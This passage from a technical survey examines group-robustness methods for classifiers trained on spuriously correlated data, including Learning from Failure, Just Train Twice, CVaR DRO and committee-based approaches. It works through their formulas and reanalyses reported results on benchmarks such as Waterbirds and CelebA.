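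They proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates a network on one small batch at a time, makes a two-layer network learn the third value first and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies the bias-aligned examples confidently, they produce little gradient, and the true rule stays suppressed. As $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on bias-aligned examples and 0% on bias-conflicting ones, even when there is roughly enough data to learn the true rule if the third value were uninformative. The full theorem covers only very strong correlations, where $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. But the analysis of the first phase, in which the network learns the spurious feature, also holds for a constant $\lambda$. An auxiliary model needs only this phase.

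*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the spurious feature to lead, in a simplified setting where the network behaves almost linearly:

$$\beta^s (2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and the real feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of bias-aligned examples. The spurious feature has to be only 11% stronger than the real one at $\alpha = 0.95$, but five times as strong at $\alpha = 0.6$.

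The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects the order in which a model learns features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer, on handwritten digits with an added spurious pixel. SGD learned the dominant feature first, while Muon learned both at the same time. SGD produced the better digit classifier when the pixel was faint, and Muon produced the better one when the pixel was bright. An auxiliary model trained with Muon would probably make less informative mistakes, although the experiments did not test this.

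### How mistakes become enrichment

Suppose an auxiliary model for a two-class task predicts whatever the spurious attribute suggests, except with a small probability $\epsilon$. It then misclassifies a bias-aligned example with probability $\epsilon$ and a bias-conflicting one with probability $1 - \epsilon$. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* uses Bayes' theorem to turn this into the probability that a misclassified example is bias-conflicting. If $\pi$ is the share of bias-conflicting examples in the training set,

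$$P(\text{conflicting} \mid \text{mistake}) = \frac{\pi (1-\epsilon)}{\pi(1-\epsilon) + (1-\pi)\epsilon}.$$

On Waterbirds, $\pi$ is about 5%. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, half of the mistakes are bias-conflicting, ten times the share of such examples in the data. That share of the mistakes rises to 84% with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and falls to 17% with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Bias-aligned examples are so numerous that even a modest error rate on them makes them a large part of the mistakes. A good auxiliary model therefore has to follow the spurious attribute almost perfectly. If it trains too briefly, it makes too many mistakes on bias-aligned examples, and if it trains too long, it learns the bias-conflicting examples as well.

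If the network learns both features at once, there may be no good moment to stop training. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built datasets from logical functions whose difficulty they could set. In one, the label depended on the product of ten $\pm 1$ values and the spurious attribute on the product of four, which is much easier to learn. The network learned the spurious attribute early, and its mistakes identified the bias-conflicting examples well.

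In another dataset, both features were "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one term at a time. The network made progress on both at the same time, so its mistakes were much less informative. Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between the selected examples and the actual bias-conflicting ones by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. This score never reached 0.5, and giving the selected examples more weight did not raise worst-group accuracy. They found the same on a harder image dataset, and argue that the usual benchmarks make these methods look more effective than they are because the spurious attributes in those benchmarks are unusually simple.

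### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure (LfF), the method of Nam and colleagues, trains an auxiliary model $f_B$ and a final classifier $f_D$ simultaneously. It makes $f_B$ rely on the spurious attribute as much as possible and focuses $f_D$'s training on the examples where $f_B$ fails.

To make $f_B$ more biased, LfF replaces the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The replacement is the generalized cross-entropy (GCE):

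$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \text{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p^q \, \frac{\partial\, \text{CE}}{\partial \theta}.$$

As $q$ approaches zero, GCE becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $q$, the factor $p^q$ shrinks the gradient of every example the model currently gets wrong. The table shows this effect on the gradient with respect to the correct label's raw score for $q = 0.7$, the value Nam and colleagues used. For cross-entropy, this gradient has size $1 - p$.

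| Probability of correct label | Cross-entropy gradient | Factor $p^{0.7}$ | GCE gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.010 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.929 | 0.093 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.616 | 0.308 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.039 |

An example whose labeled class gets a probability of 0.01 has ten times the gradient of one at 0.90 under cross-entropy, but less than half under GCE. So once $f_B$ has learned the spurious attribute and confidently misclassifies a bias-conflicting example, that example barely affects its training.

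The final classifier trains on ordinary cross-entropy, but with each example multiplied by a relative-difficulty weight:

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}.$$

The weight is close to 1 when $f_B$ has a much higher loss on the example than $f_D$, and close to 0 when $f_B$ has a much lower loss. Here are two examples with invented probabilities.

| Example | $f_B$: probability (loss) | $f_D$: probability (loss) | Weight |
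|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned | 0.99 (0.010) | 0.70 (0.357) | 0.03 |
| Bias-conflicting | 0.05 (2.996) | 0.40 (0.916) | 0.77 |

The bias-conflicting example gets 28 times the weight of the bias-aligned one. If every example had one of these two weights and 1% were bias-conflicting, that 1% would get 22% of the total weight.

Each training step then has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of examples and update $f_B$ with the GCE loss.
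2. Compute the weight of each example from the losses of the two networks.
3. Update $f_D$ with the weighted cross-entropy loss.

After training, only $f_D$ remains in use. Individual losses fluctuate a lot, so Nam and colleagues compute the weights from their moving averages. In *Signal is Harder to Learn than Bias*, Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) note that LfF also divides each loss by the largest loss in its class.

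When 99% of Colored MNIST images were bias-aligned, LfF raised unbiased accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%. The gain disappeared when Nam and colleagues trained $f_B$ with ordinary cross-entropy instead of GCE, which left unbiased accuracy at 49.9%. An ordinary network partly learns the digits too and gets about half of the bias-conflicting images right, whereas the GCE network scored close to random guessing on them. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF reached 41.4% with GCE and 25.2% without it, compared with 22.7% for ERM. LfF therefore needs an auxiliary model deliberately trained to fail on bias-conflicting images, because an ordinary network's mistakes are not informative enough.

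Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested LfF with weaker correlations. When 0.5% of Colored MNIST examples were bias-conflicting, LfF reached 60.4% unbiased accuracy and ERM reached 43.7%. LfF did worse than ERM when the share was 10% (82.0% against 91.2%) and when it was 20% (70.2% against 94.9%). They conclude that the easy-to-learn premise probably fails at those shares. A user who doesn't know how strong the correlation is could therefore make a good classifier much worse by using LfF.

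Their own weight is simpler, $(1 - p_B)^q$, where $p_B$ is the probability that the auxiliary model assigns to the correct label. This weight does not depend on the final classifier, so it needs no moving averages. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting examples, it gave an unbiased accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 74.2% for the relative-difficulty weight in an otherwise identical network.

### Just Train Twice

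Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a plain ERM model as the auxiliary model and selects examples only once:

1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs, $T$.
2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
3. Train a second network by ERM on a dataset that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.

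The second network minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$, the method is the same as ERM. Training in the first step has to stop early, because a large network trained for long enough fits every example and leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got good results with $T$ between 40 and 60 epochs and worse ones outside that range. Using a validation set with group labels, they chose 60 epochs and an upweighting factor of 100 for Waterbirds, one epoch and a factor of 50 for CelebA, and two epochs and a factor of 6 for both text datasets.

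JTT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.7% and, averaged over the four datasets, closed about 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. It did this without GCE, perhaps partly because on Waterbirds both of its networks used an $\ell_2$ penalty of 1, the strength at which Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM fails to fit the rare groups.

### What the Waterbirds error set contains

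The natural explanation for JTT's success is that its error set consists of bias-conflicting examples. Liu and colleagues checked this with group labels, which JTT itself does not use. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 images (87.5%) in the worst group, waterbirds on land. These images made up only 19.1% of the error set, which implies a total of about 257.

The reported enrichments show what made up the rest of the error set, because a group's share of that set equals its share of the training set multiplied by its enrichment.

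| Group | Share of training set | Enrichment | Share of error set | Images (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 15.92 | 19.1% | 49 |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 6.97 | 26.5% | 68 |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 2.40 | 52.8% | 136 |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 0.02 | 1.5% | 4 |

Over half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned. The set also omits almost two thirds of the 184 landbirds on water. Its overlap with the true bias-conflicting examples is only about 0.31 by the measure of Qiu and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy still rose by 14 points, so a low overlap score does not prove that a method will fail.

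The bias-aligned waterbirds in the error set are useful. When Liu and colleagues removed them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86.0%. The set's usefulness therefore depends on how many images it contains from each group, and hardly at all on which images they are.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the waterbirds on water help because waterbirds are the rarer class, at 23% of the training images. The group counts support this. A classifier gains little from the background if waterbirds make up the same share of images on land as on water. The next table shows these shares when each image in the error set counts 100 times.

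| Training data | Waterbirds among land images | Waterbirds among water images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 85% |
| With JTT's error set upweighted | 56% | 68% |
| Same, without waterbirds on water in the set | 56% | 13% |

JTT nearly removes the correlation between background and bird type. Without the waterbirds on water in the error set, the correlation would reverse, and a water background would indicate a landbird. A smaller upweighting factor might limit the damage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a related test, where they removed all the bias-aligned examples from the error set without retuning the factor.

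However, if the error set contained exactly the bias-conflicting examples, no single factor would balance both backgrounds. Land images include 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, so balancing them would take a factor of 62. Water images include 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds, so the factor there would be about 6. If the two classes were the same size and 95% of each were bias-aligned, a factor of 19 would balance both backgrounds. The factors differ because waterbirds are scarce, and the extra waterbirds in the error set compensate for this.

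This may explain a surprising result in Liu and colleagues' appendix. When they used the true group labels to upweight all bias-conflicting examples and no others, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below the 86.7% and 81.1% that JTT reached with its imprecise error sets.

The error sets of other datasets are skewed even more towards the rare class. By the same multiplication, blond people make up 15% of the CelebA training images but about 85% of the error set. On CivilComments, toxic comments are 11% of the training set and about 96% of the error set, whichever identity they mention. On these datasets, JTT therefore does little more than indirectly give the rare class more weight.

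Class balancing needs no auxiliary model, since the class labels are known. Idrissi and colleagues sampled their training batches so that all classes were equally common. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 67.5% on CivilComments, against 67.8% for JTT and 61.3% for ERM. Averaged over the four datasets, class balancing scored 76.2%, JTT 74.1% and ERM 73.5%. On Waterbirds, all three were within a point of each other because the ERM baseline already reached 85.5%. It is therefore unclear from this comparison how much of the 14-point gain Liu and colleagues found there came from rebalancing the classes.

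MultiNLI's three classes are equally common, so any gain from JTT on this dataset cannot come from rebalancing them. The error set contained roughly 60,000 of the 206,175 sentence pairs, and the worst group's share of it was only 2.2 times its share of the training set. Liu and colleagues still found that JTT improved worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6%, but Idrissi and colleagues found no improvement, with 67.5% for JTT and 67.6% for ERM.

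### Why not simply follow the highest losses?

An older approach does without an auxiliary model and gives more weight to whichever examples currently have the highest loss. CVaR DRO, named after the conditional value at risk in finance, minimizes

$$\max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1, \quad q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

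The maximum puts as much weight as the limit allows on the highest losses, so the objective equals the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the best value Liu and colleagues found for Waterbirds, each step trains only on the 20% of examples with the highest loss.

In theory, this protects every group without group labels. If a group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, its average loss cannot exceed the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. But to cover waterbirds on land, the group most in need of protection, $\alpha$ would have to be at most 1.2%. The best-performing value was far larger, so the guarantee did not apply to that group.

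CVaR DRO improved worst-group accuracy only a little over ERM on three datasets, from 72.6% to 75.9% on Waterbirds, from 57.4% to 60.5% on CivilComments and hardly at all on MultiNLI. The gain on CelebA was larger, from 47.2% to 64.4%, but JTT reached 81.1% there. On Waterbirds, the examples with the highest loss changed constantly during training and at times included as few as 20% of the worst group. On CelebA, the best $\alpha$ was so small that CVaR DRO upweighted just 13% of the blond men, while JTT upweighted nearly 95%.

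To test whether the changing selection was to blame, Liu and colleagues made JTT more like CVaR DRO. They trained the auxiliary model for 50 epochs as before, but then replaced the error set every $K$ epochs with the final classifier's current mistakes. They retuned all the settings for each $K$.

| Epochs between updates on Waterbirds | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 77.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% |
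| Average accuracy | 89.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |

Frequent updates lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Accuracy did not rise steadily with $K$, though, since updating every 20 epochs was worse than updating every 10. Updating every 50 epochs beat standard JTT's 86.7%, so the selection apparently has to stay fixed for a long stretch but not for all of training. Frequent updates may hurt because the final classifier soon learns the upweighted examples, which then drop out of the error set and lose their extra weight. LfF also recomputes its weights at every step, but they depend largely on an auxiliary model that GCE keeps biased.

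*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general reason for the small gains. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a network is large enough to fit all its training data, repeatedly reweighting the examples leads to a model close to the one from ERM. Adding regularization too weak to affect training accuracy does not change this. The result covers a broad range of reweighting methods, so it does not by itself explain why JTT does so much better than CVaR DRO. It is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that Group DRO needs strong regularization.

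### Fragility and uncertainty instead of early mistakes

Selecting examples by early mistakes requires choosing when to stop training the auxiliary model. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids that choice by examining a fully trained network, which no longer makes mistakes on its training data. Such a network can classify bias-aligned examples by a shared rule but has to memorize many of the bias-conflicting ones. Kumar expected memorized answers to be more fragile, and tested this by blurring each Waterbirds training image and recording whether the prediction changed.

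It changed for about 70% of the images in both bias-conflicting groups, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Of the 462 images the test flagged, 169 were bias-conflicting. Kumar then retrained the network, sampling equally from four sets, the flagged and unflagged images of each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%; with true group labels, it was 85.8%. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single run on one dataset with one strength of blur, and the ERM baseline is low for Waterbirds.

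Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, keep the mistakes but weight each one by the model's uncertainty. They start from a network trained by ERM and retrain its last layer to output an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of the $K$ classes instead of a single probability. The evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities, with parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. With $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$, the predicted probability of class $k$ and the uncertainty are

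$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

With two classes and evidence of 8 and 0, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the uncertainty is 0.2. With evidence of 89 and 9, the probabilities are the same but the uncertainty is 0.02. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. The loss is $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$, plus a penalty on evidence to keep the model from becoming overconfident.

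A second stage retrains the last layer again, using class-balanced sampling and a penalty on moving far from the first stage's weights. Examples that the first-stage model classified correctly get weight 1, and misclassified examples get weight $u$. Because $u$ is never greater than 1, the formula as printed never gives a mistake more weight than a correct example, although Ye and colleagues describe it as upweighting the mistakes in proportion to their uncertainty. A waterbird on land that the model confidently classifies as a landbird would get almost no weight, whereas JTT would count it 100 times.

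The method nevertheless reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. The data probably contributed a lot to the Waterbirds score, because both stages train on half of the validation set, where each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. Class-balanced sampling from such data balances all four groups without group labels, much as Kirichenko and colleagues did with labels when they retrained the last layer. In CelebA's validation set, only 6% of blond people are men, so the result there is better evidence for the method. The CelebA ablations varied the class balancing and the two penalties but always kept the uncertainty weight, so they do not show how much that weight contributes.

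## What does a committee add to a single biased model?

Learning from Failure (LfF) and Just Train Twice (JTT) each rely on one auxiliary model. If that model fails on the wrong examples, the final classifier will emphasize them too. A committee uses several auxiliary models instead and weights each example by how many of them classify it correctly, so one model's chance errors have less effect.

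### Why one auxiliary model is unreliable

Kim and colleagues trained single auxiliary models on CelebA hair colour and measured what share of their mistakes were blond men. The share varied strongly with the learning rate, and by up to four percentage points between models that differed only in their random initial weights. These models also classified some of the blond men differently from one another.

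Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*. They used BFFHQ, a set of portraits labelled young or old in which most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. Gender shows in many visual cues, and a network may pick up only some of them. They trained five networks from different initial weights and mapped which parts of each face most influenced the prediction. The influential area covered 98% of the lips and 5% of the eyebrows for one network, and 18% of the lips and 74% of the eyebrows for another. One network can therefore treat an image as bias-aligned while another treats it as bias-conflicting.

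Methods with a single auxiliary model were also unreliable in other tests. In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024), LfF was highly unstable on one task, and JTT did not improve on ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. In *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024), LfF was sensitive to its settings on a biased version of CelebA and sometimes did worse than ordinary training when 1% or 5% of the images were bias-conflicting.

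LfF uses the generalized cross-entropy (GCE) loss to keep its auxiliary model biased, but this only partly succeeds. In *Echoes*, Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) trained auxiliary models for 30 epochs on CelebA and UrbanCars. With both GCE and ordinary cross-entropy, the error rate on bias-conflicting training images kept falling, so the models' mistakes became less and less informative.

### How Learning with Biased Committee works

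Kim and colleagues call their method Learning with Biased Committee (LWBC). It starts with a self-supervised backbone, which learns features from the training images without class labels. They used BYOL, a method that trains a network to produce matching features for differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same image. Since the class labels play no part, the backbone has less reason to tie gender to hair colour. (For CelebA, they varied only brightness and contrast, because a backbone that ignored colour would be useless for recognizing blond hair.)

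The committee members and the main classifier each consist of two small layers on top of this backbone, so even 40 members are cheap to train. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train the backbone and freeze it.
2. Draw $m$ random subsets of the training set and assign one to each of the $m$ members.
3. Train each member on its own subset for three to five epochs as a warm-up.
4. Take a batch of training examples and count how many members classify each one correctly.
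5. Turn the counts into weights and update the main classifier with the weighted cross-entropy loss.
6. Update each member on the true labels of its own examples and on the main classifier's outputs for all the others.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until training ends, then discard the committee.

If $c(x)$ members classify example $x$ correctly, its weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{c(x)/m + \alpha}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ limits the weight to $1/\alpha$. Kim and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.02, which gives the following weights for a committee of 40.

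| Members that are right | Share | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 22.2 |
| 4 | 10% | 8.3 |
| 10 | 25% | 3.7 |
| 20 | 50% | 1.92 |
| 40 | 100% | 0.98 |

An example's weight falls steeply as the first few committee members classify it correctly. One correct member cuts the weight by more than half, while the difference between 20 and 40 correct members is small in absolute terms. LWBC therefore mainly emphasizes examples that almost every member gets wrong. If all 40 members misclassified every blond man in CelebA and nobody else, blond men would account for about 30% of the total weight, compared with 0.9% under ERM.

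Step 6 uses distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Let $g(x)$ be the main classifier's raw scores, $f_l(x)$ those of member $l$, and $S_l$ that member's subset. The distillation loss for a batch $B$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \sum_{l=1}^{m} \sum_{x \in B \setminus S_l} \text{KL}\!\left(\text{softmax}\frac{g(x)}{\tau},\ \text{softmax}\frac{f_l(x)}{\tau}\right),$$

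where KL measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are and a larger $\tau$ makes the probabilities more even. Each member minimizes a mixture of this loss and ordinary cross-entropy on its own subset. On CelebA, distillation makes up 60% of the mixture.

As the main classifier learns the easier bias-conflicting examples, the committee members learn them too, and those examples get less weight. Training then emphasizes the examples that the main classifier still gets wrong. When Kim and colleagues used distillation on ImageNet-9, a nine-class subset of ImageNet, the members' average accuracy rose along with the main classifier's. Without distillation, the members' accuracy stayed flat or fell.

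LWBC benefits from this feedback even though it adjusts its weights at every step, whereas Liu and colleagues found that frequent updates to JTT's error set lowered its accuracy. A likely reason is that each committee member also keeps training on the true labels of its own biased subset, which prevents the committee from becoming a copy of the main classifier.

### Why the subsets are small

On CelebA, each member gets 300 of the 162,770 training images. On average, these include about 42 blond women and two or three blond men, the same ratio as in the full training set. Most of the blond examples therefore support the association between blond hair and women, and very few contradict it.

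Small subsets also prevent memorization. About 7% of the training images belong to any of the 40 subsets, so the members never train on the true labels of the other 93%. A network trained on every image could eventually fit all 1,387 blond men, but the committee members can classify most of them correctly only by using a general rule. The subsets also make the members differ. For example, about one in 13 subsets contains no blond men, and the rest contain different ones.

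This works only if a few hundred images are enough to learn the spurious attribute. Hu and colleagues found that this number is nearly enough. They trained networks to recognize smiles in CelebA images, with gender and age both as spurious attributes. A network trained on 8,000 images classified 98.4% of bias-aligned test images correctly, and one trained on only 800 of them classified 94.0% correctly. The drop was larger on UrbanCars, where accuracy fell from 92.4% to 80.0%.

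An experiment by Lee and colleagues also supports small subsets, though they ran it for another purpose. They trained LfF's auxiliary model on reduced data and the final classifier on the full training set. When they kept 20% of the bias-aligned and 20% of the bias-conflicting images, which left the proportions unchanged, the final classifier's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2% on Colored MNIST, from 62.1% to 69.1% on BFFHQ, and from 53.1% to 60.8% on Dogs & Cats, where fur colour is the spurious attribute. The auxiliary model used ordinary cross-entropy, which probably made memorization a bigger problem than it would have been with GCE.

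### What each part contributes on CelebA

Kim and colleagues tested the parts of LWBC separately on CelebA hair colour. Every row in the table uses the same self-supervised backbone, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Auxiliary models | Training data for each | Distillation | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | – | – | 38.5% ± 4.1 |
| 1, with JTT's weights | All | No | 57.7% ± 11.5 |
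| 1 | All | No | 64.1% ± 2.4 |
| 1 | Random subset | No | 72.7% ± 11.7 |
| 1 | Random subset | Yes | 77.9% ± 3.1 |
| 40 | All | No | 78.0% ± 4.3 |
| 40 | Random subsets | No | 81.3% ± 2.3 |
| 40 | Random subsets | Yes | 85.5% ± 1.4 |

A single auxiliary model trained on all the data raises worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points, more than half of the total gain of 47. With one model, the formula gives only two weights, 50 for a mistake and 0.98 for a correct answer. This variant therefore resembles JTT, except that it recomputes the weights throughout training.

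Going from one model to 40 on the full data adds another 14 points, but a single model trained on a random subset with distillation does equally well, at 77.9%. Comparing one member with 40 while keeping everything else the same gives the best estimate of the committee's own contribution, which is 8.6 points without distillation and 7.6 with it. The committee also makes the outcome more predictable, reducing the standard deviation without distillation from 11.7 points for one member to 2.3 for 40. Accuracy rises with the number of members up to about 40 and changes little after that.

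Distillation adds 4.2 points to the committee and 5.2 to a single member. The contribution of the subsets is less clear. For 40 members, it appears to be 3.3 points, less than the standard deviation of the runs on the full data. Kim and colleagues' table lists the 78.0% result as a run without distillation, but their text describes how they computed the distillation loss for the same experiment. If they used distillation, the result should be compared with 85.5%, and the subsets contribute 7.5 points.

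The backbone matters at least as much as any of these parts. Kim and colleagues repeated the main steps on three frozen backbones.

| Worst-group accuracy by frozen backbone | ERM | Committee | Committee with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CelebA with class labels | 45.2% | 54.0% | 61.1% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 28.0% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Self-supervised on CelebA | 38.5% | 81.3% | 85.5% |

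Of the three backbones, the one trained with CelebA's class labels gave the best result for ERM and the worst for the committee. Its committee result without distillation also had a standard deviation of 27.0 points, so a single run is almost useless for predicting the result of another. A plausible explanation is that this backbone had already fitted the training labels, including those of many blond men. The members could then classify these men correctly from the features alone, so they made few informative mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar problem when they retrained a last layer on examples that the backbone had already seen.

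Another of Kim and colleagues' tables gives 80.8% for LWBC without self-supervised features. This differs from the results for both of the other backbones in the table above, and Kim and colleagues do not say which backbone they used. The advantage of self-supervision could therefore be anything from 5 to 24 points.

### Where the backbone does most of the work

On other datasets, the self-supervised backbone accounts for most of LWBC's improvement over ERM. BAR (Biased Action Recognition) contains images of people doing six kinds of action, such as climbing and diving, mostly in the usual place for each. NICO's classes are ten kinds of animal, and the spurious attribute is the context, such as grass for dogs. Some of its test images have an animal in a context where it never appears in the training set. On ImageNet-9, the spurious attribute is texture. Kim and colleagues also tested the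 ImageNet-9 classifiers on ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that an ordinary ImageNet classifier got wrong.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | Best earlier label-free method | ERM on self-supervised features | LWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, bias-conflicting accuracy | 35.3% | 52.3% | 60.9% | 62.0% |
| NICO, test accuracy | 42.6% | 46.6% | 52.2% | 52.8% |
| ImageNet-9, unbiased accuracy | 88.8% | 95.2% | 93.2% | 93.0% |
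| ImageNet-A, test accuracy | 24.9% | 32.8% | 34.2% | 36.0% |
| CelebA heavy make-up, bias-conflicting accuracy | 33.8% | 45.5% | 39.5% | 51.3% |

On BAR and NICO, the backbone alone provides about 95% of the gain over ERM, and the committee adds roughly one point or less. On ImageNet-9, the committee makes no difference. It matters more on CelebA, where it adds 12 points when the task is to recognize heavy make-up and gender is the spurious attribute.

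The small subset sizes may be part of the reason. On BAR and NICO, each member trained on only 10 images. For NICO, that averages one image per class, which is hardly enough to learn which context goes with which animal. The members' mistakes could then come more from having learned little overall than from relying on the context.

The BAR results also depend on an unusually weak baseline. Lee and colleagues report 70.6% for ERM on BAR with a pretrained network, and *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) reports 68.0%. Both studies used training sets with about 1% bias-conflicting images, as Kim and colleagues did. The data splits differ, so the comparison is rough, but both ERM scores are higher than LWBC's 62.0%. Kim and colleagues initialized their BAR and NICO backbones with ImageNet weights before the self-supervised training. Unless their ERM baseline started from the same weights, part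 of the apparent benefit of self-supervision may come from ImageNet.

A classifier built on a strong backbone can still do poorly on some groups. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary linear classifier on features from CLIP, a large model pretrained to match images with text. On UrbanCars, its overall accuracy was 81.2%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 38.7%.

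Kim and colleagues acknowledge that LWBC's self-supervised training usually takes longer to converge than supervised training, which increases the computation the whole method needs. They also acknowledge that the random subsets cause noticeable variation between runs on CelebA, though not on the other datasets. For heavy make-up, the standard deviation of the bias-conflicting accuracy was 5.7 points.

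### Filtering the auxiliary model's training data

Lee and colleagues use an ensemble for a different purpose. Their method, BiasEnsemble, keeps LfF's single auxiliary model but first uses the ensemble to remove likely bias-conflicting examples from that model's training data. They reason that these examples are noise for a model meant to learn only the spurious attribute.

The method uses five networks to choose which examples to remove from the auxiliary model's training set. Each network starts from different initial weights and trains with the GCE loss for only 1,000 steps. An example counts as bias-aligned for a network if the network gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.99. The method removes an example if it is bias-aligned for fewer than three of the five networks. The final classifier still trains on every example, weighted as in LfF.

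The table compares BiasEnsemble with LfF when about 1% of the training images are bias-conflicting. It also includes a simpler way to use several models. Lee and colleagues trained five of LfF's auxiliary models on the full data and averaged their outputs.

| Accuracy | LfF | Five averaged auxiliary models | Filter with one network | Filter with five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 76.8% | 66.7% | 79.5% | 81.2% |
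| BFFHQ | 69.2% | 69.1% | 71.5% | 75.1% |
| Dogs & Cats | 71.7% | 71.9% | 77.0% | 81.5% |
| BAR | 70.2% | 71.8% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

Lee and colleagues call these scores unbiased accuracies, but the test sets for BFFHQ, Dogs & Cats and BAR contain only bias-conflicting images. They also reported the best test accuracy from each run, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* reports a similar gain on BAR, from 68.3% for LfF to 71.7% with BiasEnsemble.

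Averaging five auxiliary models hardly helped on two datasets and lowered the score by ten points on Colored MNIST. All five trained on the same bias-conflicting images, and Lee and colleagues found that each gradually learned the real features from them. Adding models helps little if they all lose their bias in the same way. LWBC avoids this with small subsets, and BiasEnsemble with a filter. Kim and colleagues' 40 members are a partial exception because they also did well on the full CelebA data, but they were small classifiers on frozen features and had less capacity to memorize.

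Using five networks instead of one mainly makes the filter's errors fewer and more consistent. On Dogs & Cats, the filter with five networks kept 89% of the bias-aligned images and 9.5% of the bias-conflicting ones, compared with 86% and 12% for one network. The standard deviation of the final accuracy fell from 6.6 points to 1.1. On BAR, however, about half of the 14 bias-conflicting images passed the filter even with five networks, which Lee and colleagues describe as a limitation.

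A stricter filter can remove too many bias-aligned examples, which the auxiliary model needs to learn the spurious attribute well. When Lee and colleagues tightened the voting rule on BFFHQ, the filter kept only 2% of the bias-conflicting images but also only 57% of the bias-aligned ones, and accuracy fell from 75.1% to 70.0%.

BiasEnsemble's five short runs add only 5,000 steps to LfF's 50,000, and they need no extra memory because the networks train one after another. Giving LfF 5,000 extra steps without the filter raised its accuracy by 3.3 points on Dogs & Cats and by less than two points on the other datasets.

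Hu and colleagues get a similar effect from a single auxiliary model. After each epoch, their method, Echoes, halves the weight of every example that the model misclassifies. It skips classes with a high error rate because the model has not learned those yet. The examples that the model gets wrong therefore count less and less in its training, and it keeps misclassifying them. The final classifier trains with the inverse weights, so ten mistakes multiply an example's weight by 1,024 before the method balances the classes.

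Echoes reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.7% on the smile task with two spurious attributes, compared with 38.7% for JTT and 36.0% for ERM. Its mean accuracy over all groups was 69.5%, below ERM's 76.0%. Hu and colleagues did not include LWBC in their comparison, so it is unclear whether a committee would have done better than one carefully protected model.

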